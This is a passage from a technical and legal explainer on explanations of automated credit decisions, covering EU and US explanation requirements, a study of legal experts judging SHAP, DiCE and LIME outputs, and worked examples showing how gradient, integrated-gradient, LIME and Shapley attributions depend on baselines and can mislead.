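None of these three provisions uses the word "faithful", so anyone testing an explanation method against them has to interpret them first. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), a legal expert grouped the AI Act's demands by whom an explanation is for and what it explains. The paper translates these demands into three measurable properties: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. It marks each property as mandatory, desirable or unspecified, and ranks explanation methods accordingly. This approach is sensible, but the ranking depends on the translation, and a court could read the same words differently. The paper also notes that legal explanations may include more than causal accounts, and these measurements don't capture the non-causal parts.

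### Reasons in American refusal letters

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), US law gives people no general right to an explanation, but it does give them one for credit decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that denies someone credit to give specific reasons. In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interpreted this to mean that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its model is too complex to explain.

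The CFPB has since withdrawn that guidance. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal of Circular 2022-03, on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, to 12 May 2025. The list in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules Policy Statements* (2025) also includes Circular 2023-03, on the sample forms that lenders use for refusal notices. The CFPB withdrew the 67 documents together because it had adopted a policy of not issuing guidance. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the CFPB did not question the content or conclusions of any of them in its notice, and said it would consider reinstating some.

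The statute still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and a court could reach the same conclusion about complex models without the circulars. But lenders and applicants no longer have an official statement of that conclusion. Some states and cities have added their own rules. New York City requires bias audits and notice for automated hiring tools, and a Colorado law due to take effect on 1 January 2027 requires explanations of consequential decisions.

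A duty to give specific reasons suits the points scorecard, where a lender can list the factors in order of how many points each one took off. For the two-input network, the lender could give "new address" as a specific reason, since the applicant would have got the loan with an old address. But "old job" would be equally true, since she would also have got the loan with a new job. Either letter would mislead her by suggesting that one factor counted against her on its own. The specific reason is the combination of a new address and an old job, which neither letter mentions.

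### What legal experts thought of actual explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether the output of existing explanation software would satisfy the GDPR. The researchers invented a bank that uses a model to score loan applicants and refuses anyone with a risk score of 0.5 or higher. The model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. They trained it on German credit data, and it was right about 81.5% of the time.

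The experts played the bank's internal legal consultant and judged explanations meant for ordinary customers. The explanations came from three programs, one of which produced two kinds:

- SHAP gives each input a number for its contribution to the score. A global version summarizes the whole model, and a local version covers a single customer.
- DiCE shows similar imaginary customers who would have got the loan.
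- LORE gives one rule that accounts for the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

For the refused applicant, DiCE might show one person with both changes and another with neither. LORE might produce rules in which a new address with an old job leads to refusal and a new address with a new job leads to approval.

State and colleagues contacted about thirty experts. Nine completed the questionnaire, and the researchers conducted six interviews of about half an hour each. All nine saw the global SHAP chart and two of the three explanations of individual decisions. The individual explanations covered two refused customers, one who really was a high risk and one whom the model had misjudged.

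Most participants found that the explanations did not help them understand the decision or assess whether it was lawful. They thought the global chart was especially poor because it didn't concern the customer. Opinions on local SHAP were divided. DiCE did somewhat better. A small majority said a customer could use it to contest the decision, though they found it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. LORE got the most mixed reviews. One interviewee said the material was hard to understand for "even me, who has read a paper or two".

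Paragraph 62 of the Court of Justice's judgment suggests that the kind of explanation DiCE gives may be enough. One of the experts thought such an explanation would please customers, because it tells them how to improve their chances before they reapply, but found that it didn't help to assess the risk of discrimination. An applicant who learns that a new job would have got her the loan still doesn't know whether the lender was entitled to refuse her. State and colleagues also found that SHAP was far more widely used, with 193 million downloads of its software by February 2024, against 1.5 million for DiCE. If national courts follow paragraph 62, many companies may therefore be using the wrong kind of tool.

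Some of the experts doubted that contesting a decision requires understanding it. One wrote that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". An interviewee cared more about having an efficient procedure than about whether anyone could understand the rules. This view is reasonable, and the credit directive's right to human review would help an applicant who knows only that the lender refused her. But if neither the applicant nor the reviewer knows why the network refused the application, the reviewer can only approve the decision on trust or assess the application again without the network.

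Several participants wanted the bank to justify its decision as well as explain it, by saying why those factors should count and which legal rules allow the bank to use them. A method that examines only the model can't provide that justification, because it would give the same explanation whether the network learned from borrowers' defaults or from a prejudiced loan officer's decisions. The bank would have to justify the rule with evidence from outside the model. One interviewee argued that explanations are for understanding causes and were never meant to show that a decision is lawful.

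*An Uninterpretable Right* goes further, arguing that rights to an explanation are reassuring but misleading because legal and machine reasoning are so different. The two-input network is too simple to settle this, but it shows that a machine's decisions can have a short, true explanation even if the machine has no reasons in the legal sense. The objection is stronger for large networks, and for applicants who mistake an explanation of the rule for a justification of it.

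State and colleagues' study is small, and only four participants assessed LORE. The participants were lawyers imagining what customers would understand, and no customers took part. The researchers recommend plain text alongside charts, a combination of global and local information, and layers that let readers ask for more detail. These would make an explanation more intelligible, and perhaps easier to use in a complaint. But the researchers assumed that every explanation was true to the model, so the lawyers never had to consider whether the numbers on a SHAP chart reflect how the model reached its decision.

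## How does post-hoc attribution divide a decision among the inputs?

The SHAP charts that State and colleagues showed to legal experts are post-hoc explanations, because a separate program computes their numbers after training, and attributions, because they divide the output among the inputs. Anyone with the refused applicant's log can compute an attribution, but the result depends on choices that the log doesn't contain. Different reasonable choices assign the whole refusal to her new address, all of it to her old job, or none of it to either.

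### The gradient

The gradient is the simplest attribution. For each input, it is the rate at which the output changes when that input increases slightly and the others stay the same. For the address, this rate is written ∂y/∂a. On the points scorecard, the rates are the weights, and multiplying each weight by the applicant's matching input gives the points she received, which are 3, 2 and 0.

In the lender's network, the output depends only on the sum a + b. When the sum is between 0 and 1, the gradients with respect to a and b are both 1. Above 1, the second hidden unit is active and both gradients are 1 − 2 = −1. The refused applicant's gradient is undefined because her sum is exactly 1, where the slope switches from 1 to −1.

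Software still has to return a number, so it usually treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as 0, which gives 1 for both inputs. A reader would conclude that a new job would push her further toward refusal, although it would get her the loan.

The second lender's network, ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), has a gradient at (1, 0) of 1 for the address and −1 for the job, which describes her situation much better. The two networks make the same decisions but have different gradients because a gradient depends on how the network treats fractional inputs. Reordering or rescaling the hidden units doesn't change the gradient. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls this property implementation invariance, meaning that the attribution depends only on the function the network computes.

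Gradients also fail where the output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although increasing x from 0 to 2 has raised the output from 0 to 1.

Computing the gradient requires only the input and the weights, which are both in the log. But the gradient measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and some inputs, such as a person's job, can't change by a tiny amount.

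### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. The user first picks a baseline x′, a reference input to compare with the actual one. The program moves from the baseline to the actual input in a straight line, computes the gradient at many points along the way, and averages the results. It then multiplies each input's average by the difference between its actual and baseline values:

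IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the one-input example, the baseline is 0 and the actual input is x = 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of that path and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is ½. The input's attribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full rise in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

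If the baseline for the refused applicant, (1, 0), is someone with neither change, (0, 0), only the address changes, from 0 to 1, and the slope is always 1. The address gets (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 and the job gets 0. If the baseline is someone with both changes, (1, 1), only the job changes, from 1 to 0, and the slope is always −1. The job gets (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 and the address gets 0. The network approves both baseline applicants and both calculations are correct, but the first assigns the whole refusal to the address and the second assigns it to the job.

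The slope is 1 for the first half of the path from (0, 0) to the approved applicant with both changes, and −1 for the second half. The average is 0, so both inputs get 0. But the lender would have refused her if she had only one of the changes.

The method needs the weights, and the network must accept inputs between the baseline and the actual input. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 gradient calculations to come within 5% of the exact result. Engineers can use the attributions to find problems in a network. In one that predicts how molecules behave, several atoms had identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not address interactions between inputs.

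### LIME's local linear fit

LIME replaces the model, in the neighborhood of one case, with a weighted sum that a person can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
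4. Fit a weighted sum g, limited to a few inputs, to the model's outputs.

The fit minimizes the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the copies z. Here π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighborhood. The slopes of g are the attribution. LIME has to run the model but doesn't need access to its weights.

With two yes/no inputs, there are only four possible copies. If all four count equally, the best fit is g = 0.5, with a slope of zero for both inputs. The result changes if closer copies count more. The applicants (0, 0) and (1, 1) each differ from the refused applicant in one input, and (0, 1) differs in both. Taking D² as the number of differing inputs gives these slopes:

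| Width σ | Slope for new address | Slope for new job |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| 1 | 0.46 | −0.46 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| all copies equal | 0 | 0 |

The narrowest neighborhood gives the most useful explanation, that the new address counted against her and a new job would have helped. But this explanation holds only near her case. For someone with a new job and an old address, the same weighted sum predicts about −0.9, while the network outputs 1.

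LIME's explanation also depends on how it makes the copies. Ribeiro and colleagues' procedure for text deletes words but never adds them. If the lender treated each change on the form as a word, LIME would try only (1, 0) and (0, 0), and would never test a new job.

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a model may have no faithful linear explanation if it is highly non-linear even near the case in question. They suggest telling the user how well the sum fits, which would help here. Two zero slopes with a perfect fit would mean that the inputs don't matter, but with equal weights the fit accounts for none of the variation.

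LIME can still expose a bad model. One classifier correctly labeled 94% of test messages as about Christianity or atheism. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them in the atheism group.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If they arrive one at a time and each gets credit for the change in profit when she arrives, her Shapley value is her average credit over all possible orders of arrival.

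In an attribution, the inputs take the place of the employees and the model's output takes the place of the profit. Inputs that have "arrived" have the applicant's values, and the rest have the baseline's. Write v(S) for the output when the inputs in the set S have arrived. With d inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two inputs, it is always ½. Against the baseline (0, 0), the calculation is:

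| Applicant | Order of arrival | Credit to address | Credit to job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused (1, 0) | address first | 1 | 0 |
| | job first | 1 | 0 |
| | **average** | **1** | **0** |
| Approved (1, 1) | address first | 1 | −1 |
| | job first | −1 | 1 |
| | **average** | **0** | **0** |

The refused applicant's job gets an attribution of 0 because she and the baseline both have an old job. An input that matches the baseline gets no credit, even if changing it would reverse the decision.

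Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always make the same contribution get the same value.
- Dummy: an input that never makes a difference gets 0.
- Additivity: the values for the sum of two models are the sums of the values for each.

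These conditions are easy to accept, but they lead to the uninformative answer for the approved applicant. Her output and the baseline's are both 0, so efficiency requires the two attribution values to add up to 0. Symmetry requires them to be equal, so each must be 0.

### SHAP and the choice of baseline

SHAP applies the Shapley value to a model's predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* to bring several attribution methods, including LIME, under one set of conditions. They argued that symmetry followed from their other conditions, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that a method that always adds the inputs in the same order meets the other conditions without being symmetric. At the lender, such a method could always add the address first and give the approved applicant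 1 for her address and −1 for her job.

SHAP usually compares an applicant with a set of background data, such as a sample of past applicants, rather than a single baseline. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that, when the program fills in absent inputs from the background data regardless of the known ones, the result is the average of the Shapley values against each background applicant. For the refused applicant, the values are:

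| Compared with | Baseline output | Address | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither change (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both changes (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| new job only (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| someone like her (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| all four, equally | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| the two approved kinds, equally | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Real applicants are unlikely to be spread evenly over the four kinds. If 80% had neither change, 10% had only a new address, 5% had only a new job and 5% had both, the address would get 0.8 and the job 0.05. The attribution would change whenever the mix of applicants changed, even if the network and her application stayed the same.

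*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) points out that a single average baseline gives the same attributions as averaging over many baselines for linear models, but not in general. For the lender's network, using the average applicant, (0.5, 0.5), as the baseline gives both inputs an attribution of 0, because the network refuses that applicant too.

A baseline of all zeros is no more neutral, because the meaning of zero depends on how the form is worded. Chen and colleagues show that a model's attribution for being male can change from 0 to −10 when the code for "male" changes from 0 to 1. If the lender's form asked "Have you kept your job?" instead of "Do you have a new job?", an applicant who answered no to everything would have an old address and a new job. Against that baseline, the refused applicant's address and job both get 0. The scorecard's 3, 2 and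 0 also depend on comparing the applicant with one who has all zeros, but there the comparison is so natural that nobody has to mention it.

Merrick and Taly therefore want the user to choose the comparison group deliberately, as part of the question. In one of their examples, a model rejected a high-income borrower with an estimated default risk of 0.28. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got a share of 0.00. When they compared the borrower only with accepted applicants, the shares were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest share both times, but the first comparison would have suggested that the other three inputs didn't matter.

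Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the baseline the same values as the applicant for anything she can't change. If the refused applicant can't move back, the lender should compare her with someone who got the loan after changing both address and job. The whole refusal is then attributed to her old job, which she could change. This seems more useful to her than 0.25 for each input, but only if the lender tells her what the comparison was.

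An average can also hide effects that cancel out. In Merrick and Taly's model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of 3 rentals in a prediction of 210, but it had the largest attribution in more than 60% of the individual comparisons.

### Filling in the missing inputs

The user must also decide whether the values that replace absent inputs should be realistic given the known ones. Marginal Shapley values do not require this, so they may involve unrealistic applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Conditional Shapley values use only replacements that fit the known inputs. But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the distribution they require is usually unknown, so the user has to estimate it.

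Merrick and Taly illustrate the difference with an imaginary moving company that hires every man and no woman. In their made-up data, everyone who is good at lifting is a man. For a man who is good at lifting, the marginal version assigns 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting. The conditional version assigns 0.05 to each. Lifting gets credit even though the model ignores it, because knowing that someone lifts well reveals that he is a man.

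Chen and colleagues defend both versions, for different purposes. The marginal version shows which inputs the model uses, while the conditional version can reveal that a permitted input is standing in for a prohibited one. A refused applicant who asks which inputs the lender used needs the marginal version. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another option, filling in the absent inputs according to what causes what, but Chen and colleagues note that the causes are unknown in the vast majority of applications.

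### The cost of computing Shapley values

An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the inputs, which takes 2ᵈ runs per baseline for d inputs. With 20 inputs, it takes 1,048,576 runs, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider exact values generally infeasible beyond 20 inputs. Using a background set of 1,000 applicants can multiply the work by 1,000. Fast exact methods exist for some models, such as collections of decision trees, but the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast exact method that works for every model.

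Software therefore usually samples. It can draw random orders of arrival and average the credits, which takes d + 1 runs per order. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. For the approved applicant, a single order gives credits of either 1 and −1 or −1 and 1. With 100 orders, the estimates are typically off by about 0.1, and reducing the error to 0.01 takes 10,000 orders.

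Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for arbitrary models, estimates all the values at once by fitting a weighted sum, as LIME does. It weights a copy with k of the d inputs present by

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of k inputs. It also requires the sum to match the output exactly when all inputs are present and when none are. With every possible copy, the slopes equal the Shapley values, but with many inputs the program can try only a sample.

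Sampling the background data adds further error. With 100 background cases, Merrick and Taly's 95% confidence interval for the attribution to the hour of the day ran from −36 to 15 rentals, so they couldn't tell whether the hour raised or lowered the prediction. With the full test set, the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1. The calculation can also be slow. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reports that SHAP took an average of 281 seconds per image for a network that classifies handwritten digits, even with a reduced background set.

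### What the log has to record about an attribution

Two engineers with the same parameter log can compute different attributions without either making a mistake. To reproduce an attribution, they need the following:

| Method | From the parameter log | Not in the parameter log |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | input, weights | the value to use at a kink |
| Integrated gradients | input, weights | baseline, number of steps |
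| LIME | input, model version to run | rule for making copies, distance and width, number of inputs to keep, random seed |
| SHAP | input, model version to run | background data, rule for absent inputs, number of samples, random seed |

The explanation software uses this seed, so the engineers need it even if the model makes no random draws. They also need to know which output the attribution divides, since attributing a model's probability can give different results from attributing its yes/no decision.

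Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that covers these choices, along with tests of the attribution and its known weaknesses. In their example for a credit model with 14 inputs, they specify 1,000 reference cases from the training data and the marginal version, and they warn that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated. The checklist is meant for researchers and is not an established standard. A lender could adopt it for its files, but the applicant needs the comparison in her letter too. She would learn little from "Your new address counted for 1 and your job for 0" unless the letter also said that she was being compared with someone who has changed neither.

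### Adding terms for combinations

Each of these methods gives one number per input, so none reports the effect of a combination separately. Shapley interaction indices also give numbers to groups of inputs. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) introduces an index that divides the output among all groups up to a chosen size. With two inputs and a maximum size of two, each input gets the effect of changing it alone from its baseline value to the applicant's, and the pair gets the interaction between them. The four-part interaction formula still applies, with the applicant's values in place of 1 and the baseline's in place of 0.

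| Applicant and comparison | Address | Job | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (1, 1), against (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Refused (1, 0), against (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refused (1, 0), against all four equally | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The pair term improves the explanation for the approved applicant. Instead of two zeros, it shows her that each change alone counted against her and that the combination cancelled both effects. For the refused applicant, the result depends on the baseline. Against (0, 0), her pair term is 0 and the whole attribution still goes to the new address. Against all four kinds of applicant, the whole attribution goes to the pair, which matches the true reason for her refusal.

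Using interaction indices also requires choosing one. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the usual axioms no longer determine a unique answer when they are extended to groups of inputs. Suppose a rule refuses anyone with an odd number of changes out of three, and the lender compares an applicant who has all three with one who has none. If the lender reports only single inputs and pairs, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each input 1 and each pair −⅔. The Faith-Shap index, which is calculated to give the best overall approximation to the model's outputs, gives each input ⅓ and each pair 0. Both sets of scores add up to the correct output of 1, but the lender would report strong interactions between pairs only if it used the Shapley-Taylor index.

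The lists also get long. With 30 inputs, there are 465 numbers for single inputs and pairs, and the lender still has no separate term for a combination of three. Even from the single number 0.5 for "address and job", the refused applicant can't tell which combination of answers was the problem, or what change would have got her the loan.

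## Do attributions give the network's actual reasons?

The lender can compute an attribution correctly and still not know whether it describes how the network reached the refusal. With only two yes/no inputs, anyone can check by running all four cases. Nobody can check a large network this way, so researchers test attributions indirectly by replacing the network's weights, removing the inputs with the highest scores, or comparing one attribution method with another.

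### Replacing the weights with random numbers

If an attribution describes what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the attribution. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is an attribution displayed as a picture, with a score for each pixel. The researchers computed maps for a trained network, then replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps after each step.

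Randomizing the network's layers changed the gradient's map, as it should. But the map from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU, stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized, so it can't show what the network learned. It looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a network.

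With integrated gradients, a bird was still recognizable in the map after several rounds of randomizing, so a person could easily have accepted the map. But the positive and negative scores were scrambled, and their rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost immediately.

The bird remains visible because integrated gradients multiply each pixel's average slope by its difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore scores zero in any network. Likewise, if the baseline is someone with neither change, the refused applicant's job would score zero even if every weight in the lender's network were random.

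*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) answers part of this criticism. It leaves out the multiplication and finds that integrated gradients then change when the network's weights are randomized. However, without the multiplication, the scores no longer add up to the difference in output, which was one of the method's main attractions.

Passing the test is also a low bar, since the gradient passes despite misleading the refused applicant about her job.

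### Removing the top-ranked inputs

Another test is to delete the pixels that an attribution ranks highest and see whether the network's accuracy falls. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) found that accuracy can fall even when most of the useful information remains. Replacing 90% of the pixels in each image at random cut a network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The first network had failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

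They therefore retrained after every removal. For each method, they replaced the top-ranked pixels in all training and test images with the average color, trained five new networks, and measured their accuracy. A good attribution should remove the useful pixels and leave the new networks with low accuracy. These are the results with 90% of pixels removed:

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet (objects) | Food 101 (dishes) | Birdsnap (birds) |
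|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| VarGrad, using gradients | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random. VarGrad did far better. It adds random noise to the image fifteen times, computes the gradient each time, and scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies. But a measure of variation is never negative, so VarGrad can't show whether an input counted for or against an applicant.

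Retraining produces a different network from the one whose decision needs explaining, and the new network may use information that the original did not use. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the benchmark has a persistent bias involving blurry attributions, so some of the differences between methods may come from the benchmark.

A more recent paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), tries to avoid retraining the network for every test. It sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the network's training must have included that kind of change. Gradients fail the first condition because they measure the effect of very small changes, and people usually make larger ones. Methods that mask words fail the second unless the developer has trained the model on masked text.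 Training on masked text is sensible for a new model, but it doesn't help someone an existing model has already refused.

### When methods disagree

The gradient, integrated gradients and LIME can give different scores to the refused applicant's inputs, and such conflicts are common. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy had contributed to the denial or made it less likely.

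Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on tables, text and images. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much more closely on images divided into regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

Much of the disagreement followed a pattern. On the tabular data, integrated gradients consistently agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input but disagreed with the plain gradient. Integrated gradients depend on a baseline, unlike the plain gradient, so one would expect the two to disagree, and both can still be correct.

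People who have to choose between conflicting explanations often have no good way to do it. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of such explanations. About a third of the reasons participants gave for their choices concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well an explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had faced the problem at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring fidelity. Choosing by intuition is particularly risky because it favors plausible explanations over faithful ones.

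*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different attribution methods agree more often. This would make the methods less confusing, but they can agree and still mislead. For example, SHAP and integrated gradients both give two zeros to the approved applicant with both changes.

Attributions can also disagree because several networks are equally good. Suppose everyone who moves also gets a new phone number. One network could use the address and another the phone number, and both would make the same predictions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking must put the address first for one network and the phone number first for the other, so it can't be stable across the two. The paper recommends averaging over many trained models.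 That is reasonable for studying which inputs predict default, but an applicant wants to know why one particular network refused her.

### Measures of faithfulness also disagree

Measuring an explanation's fidelity doesn't settle whether it gives the network's actual reasons, because different measures can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine eight measures in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* and show that some rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Two common measures are comprehensiveness, which checks whether removing the inputs named in the explanation changes the output, and sufficiency, which checks whether keeping only those inputs leaves the output unchanged.

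At the lender, "removing" an input has to mean replacing it with another applicant's value. Suppose the replacement values come from someone with an old address and a new job:

| Reason given for the refusal | Replace the named inputs | Replace all other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| new address | approved: passes | approved: fails |
| old job | approved: passes | approved: fails |
| new address and old job | refused: fails | refused: passes |

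The last row gives the true explanation, but it fails the comprehensiveness test because replacing both values produces another applicant the lender refuses. If the replacement values come instead from someone with neither change, "new address" alone passes both tests.

A third kind of check tests whether the scores add up to the difference in output. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods designed to have this property pass automatically. The attribution that assigns the whole refusal to the address and the one that assigns it all to the job both pass.

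Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a list of important inputs is too vague to be true or false. Listing "new address" could mean that the refusal depended on the address, or that the address was enough to cause it. They think the choice of which claim to test should depend on the purpose of the explanation.

Their example is a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for American refusal letters. It groups related inputs into factors, uses Shapley values to compare the applicant with an approved reference profile, and lists the factors with the largest values. The official interpretation of Regulation B requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but a lender needn't say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. One of the interpretation's example methods compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above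 the passing mark. This supports comparing her with approved applicants, but it doesn't specify which ones the two-input lender should use, so it doesn't settle whether the lender's letter should name the address or the job.

### An attribution can leave the user guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

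Suppose two networks each turn an applicant's debt x into a risk score. One computes x/2 and the other computes 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1). The applicant's debt is 2 and the baseline is 0.

| Debt | Score from one network | Score from the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 (applicant) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

Debt is the only input, so any complete method must attribute to it the whole difference from the baseline, which is 1 for both networks. But paying off half the debt would halve the applicant's risk score under one network and double it under the other, and she can't tell from the attribution which network scored her.

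Bilodeau and colleagues generalize this trick in their proof. They pick any behavior near the applicant and any attribution, then keep the function fixed near the applicant and change it elsewhere until the comparison with the baseline gives that attribution. Linearity lets them do this for many inputs by adding up one-input functions. So for any two behaviors near the applicant, such as rising and falling, there are two models, one with each behavior, that have the same attribution.

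The result applies to any test that uses only the attribution to decide, for example, whether the output rises or falls. Take the test's success rate on the model where it does worst among those whose output rises, and do the same for those whose output falls. The two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
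- The possible models include ones that have either behavior near the applicant and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for them attributions give the right answer.

This is a worst-case result, so attributions might still work well on the networks that training produces. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

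A newer experiment on a language model also found that direction was harder to get right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered 116 of the model's internal features and compared the effects with SHAP scores. The scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.26 or 0.28, depending on the setup) but had no significant correlation with their direction. In the simpler setup, the weights of a linear model predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

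The lender's two yes/no inputs don't meet the theorem's assumptions, but a similar confusion is still possible. The approved applicant with both changes would get the same two zeros if the network approved everybody.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then running the model to test it. In their example, an engineer checks whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels that contain a watermark. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so the method can become impractical, though the refused applicant's question takes only two runs.

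### When an irrelevant input gets the higher score

Another objection to SHAP, from Marques-Silva and colleagues, is that it can give a score of zero to the only input that matters and a larger score to one that doesn't. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two yes/no inputs, x₁ and x₂. If x₁ = 1, the output is always 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is 1.5 when x₂ = 1 and −0.5 when x₂ = 0.

The case to explain is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1. As long as x₁ stays at 1, changing x₂ does nothing, so Létoffé and colleagues call x₂ irrelevant. SHAP compares this case with all four combinations, counted equally. The average output is 0.75 if neither input is fixed, 1 if only x₁ is fixed, 1.25 if only x₂ is fixed, and 1 if both are. Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives

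x₁: ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

x₂: ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

The irrelevant input gets the whole attribution, and the relevant one gets 0. In another of the paper's examples, an irrelevant input gets −0.5 and the relevant one gets 0. These values are exact, so more sampling wouldn't help.

Breaking the average down into single baselines shows what has happened:

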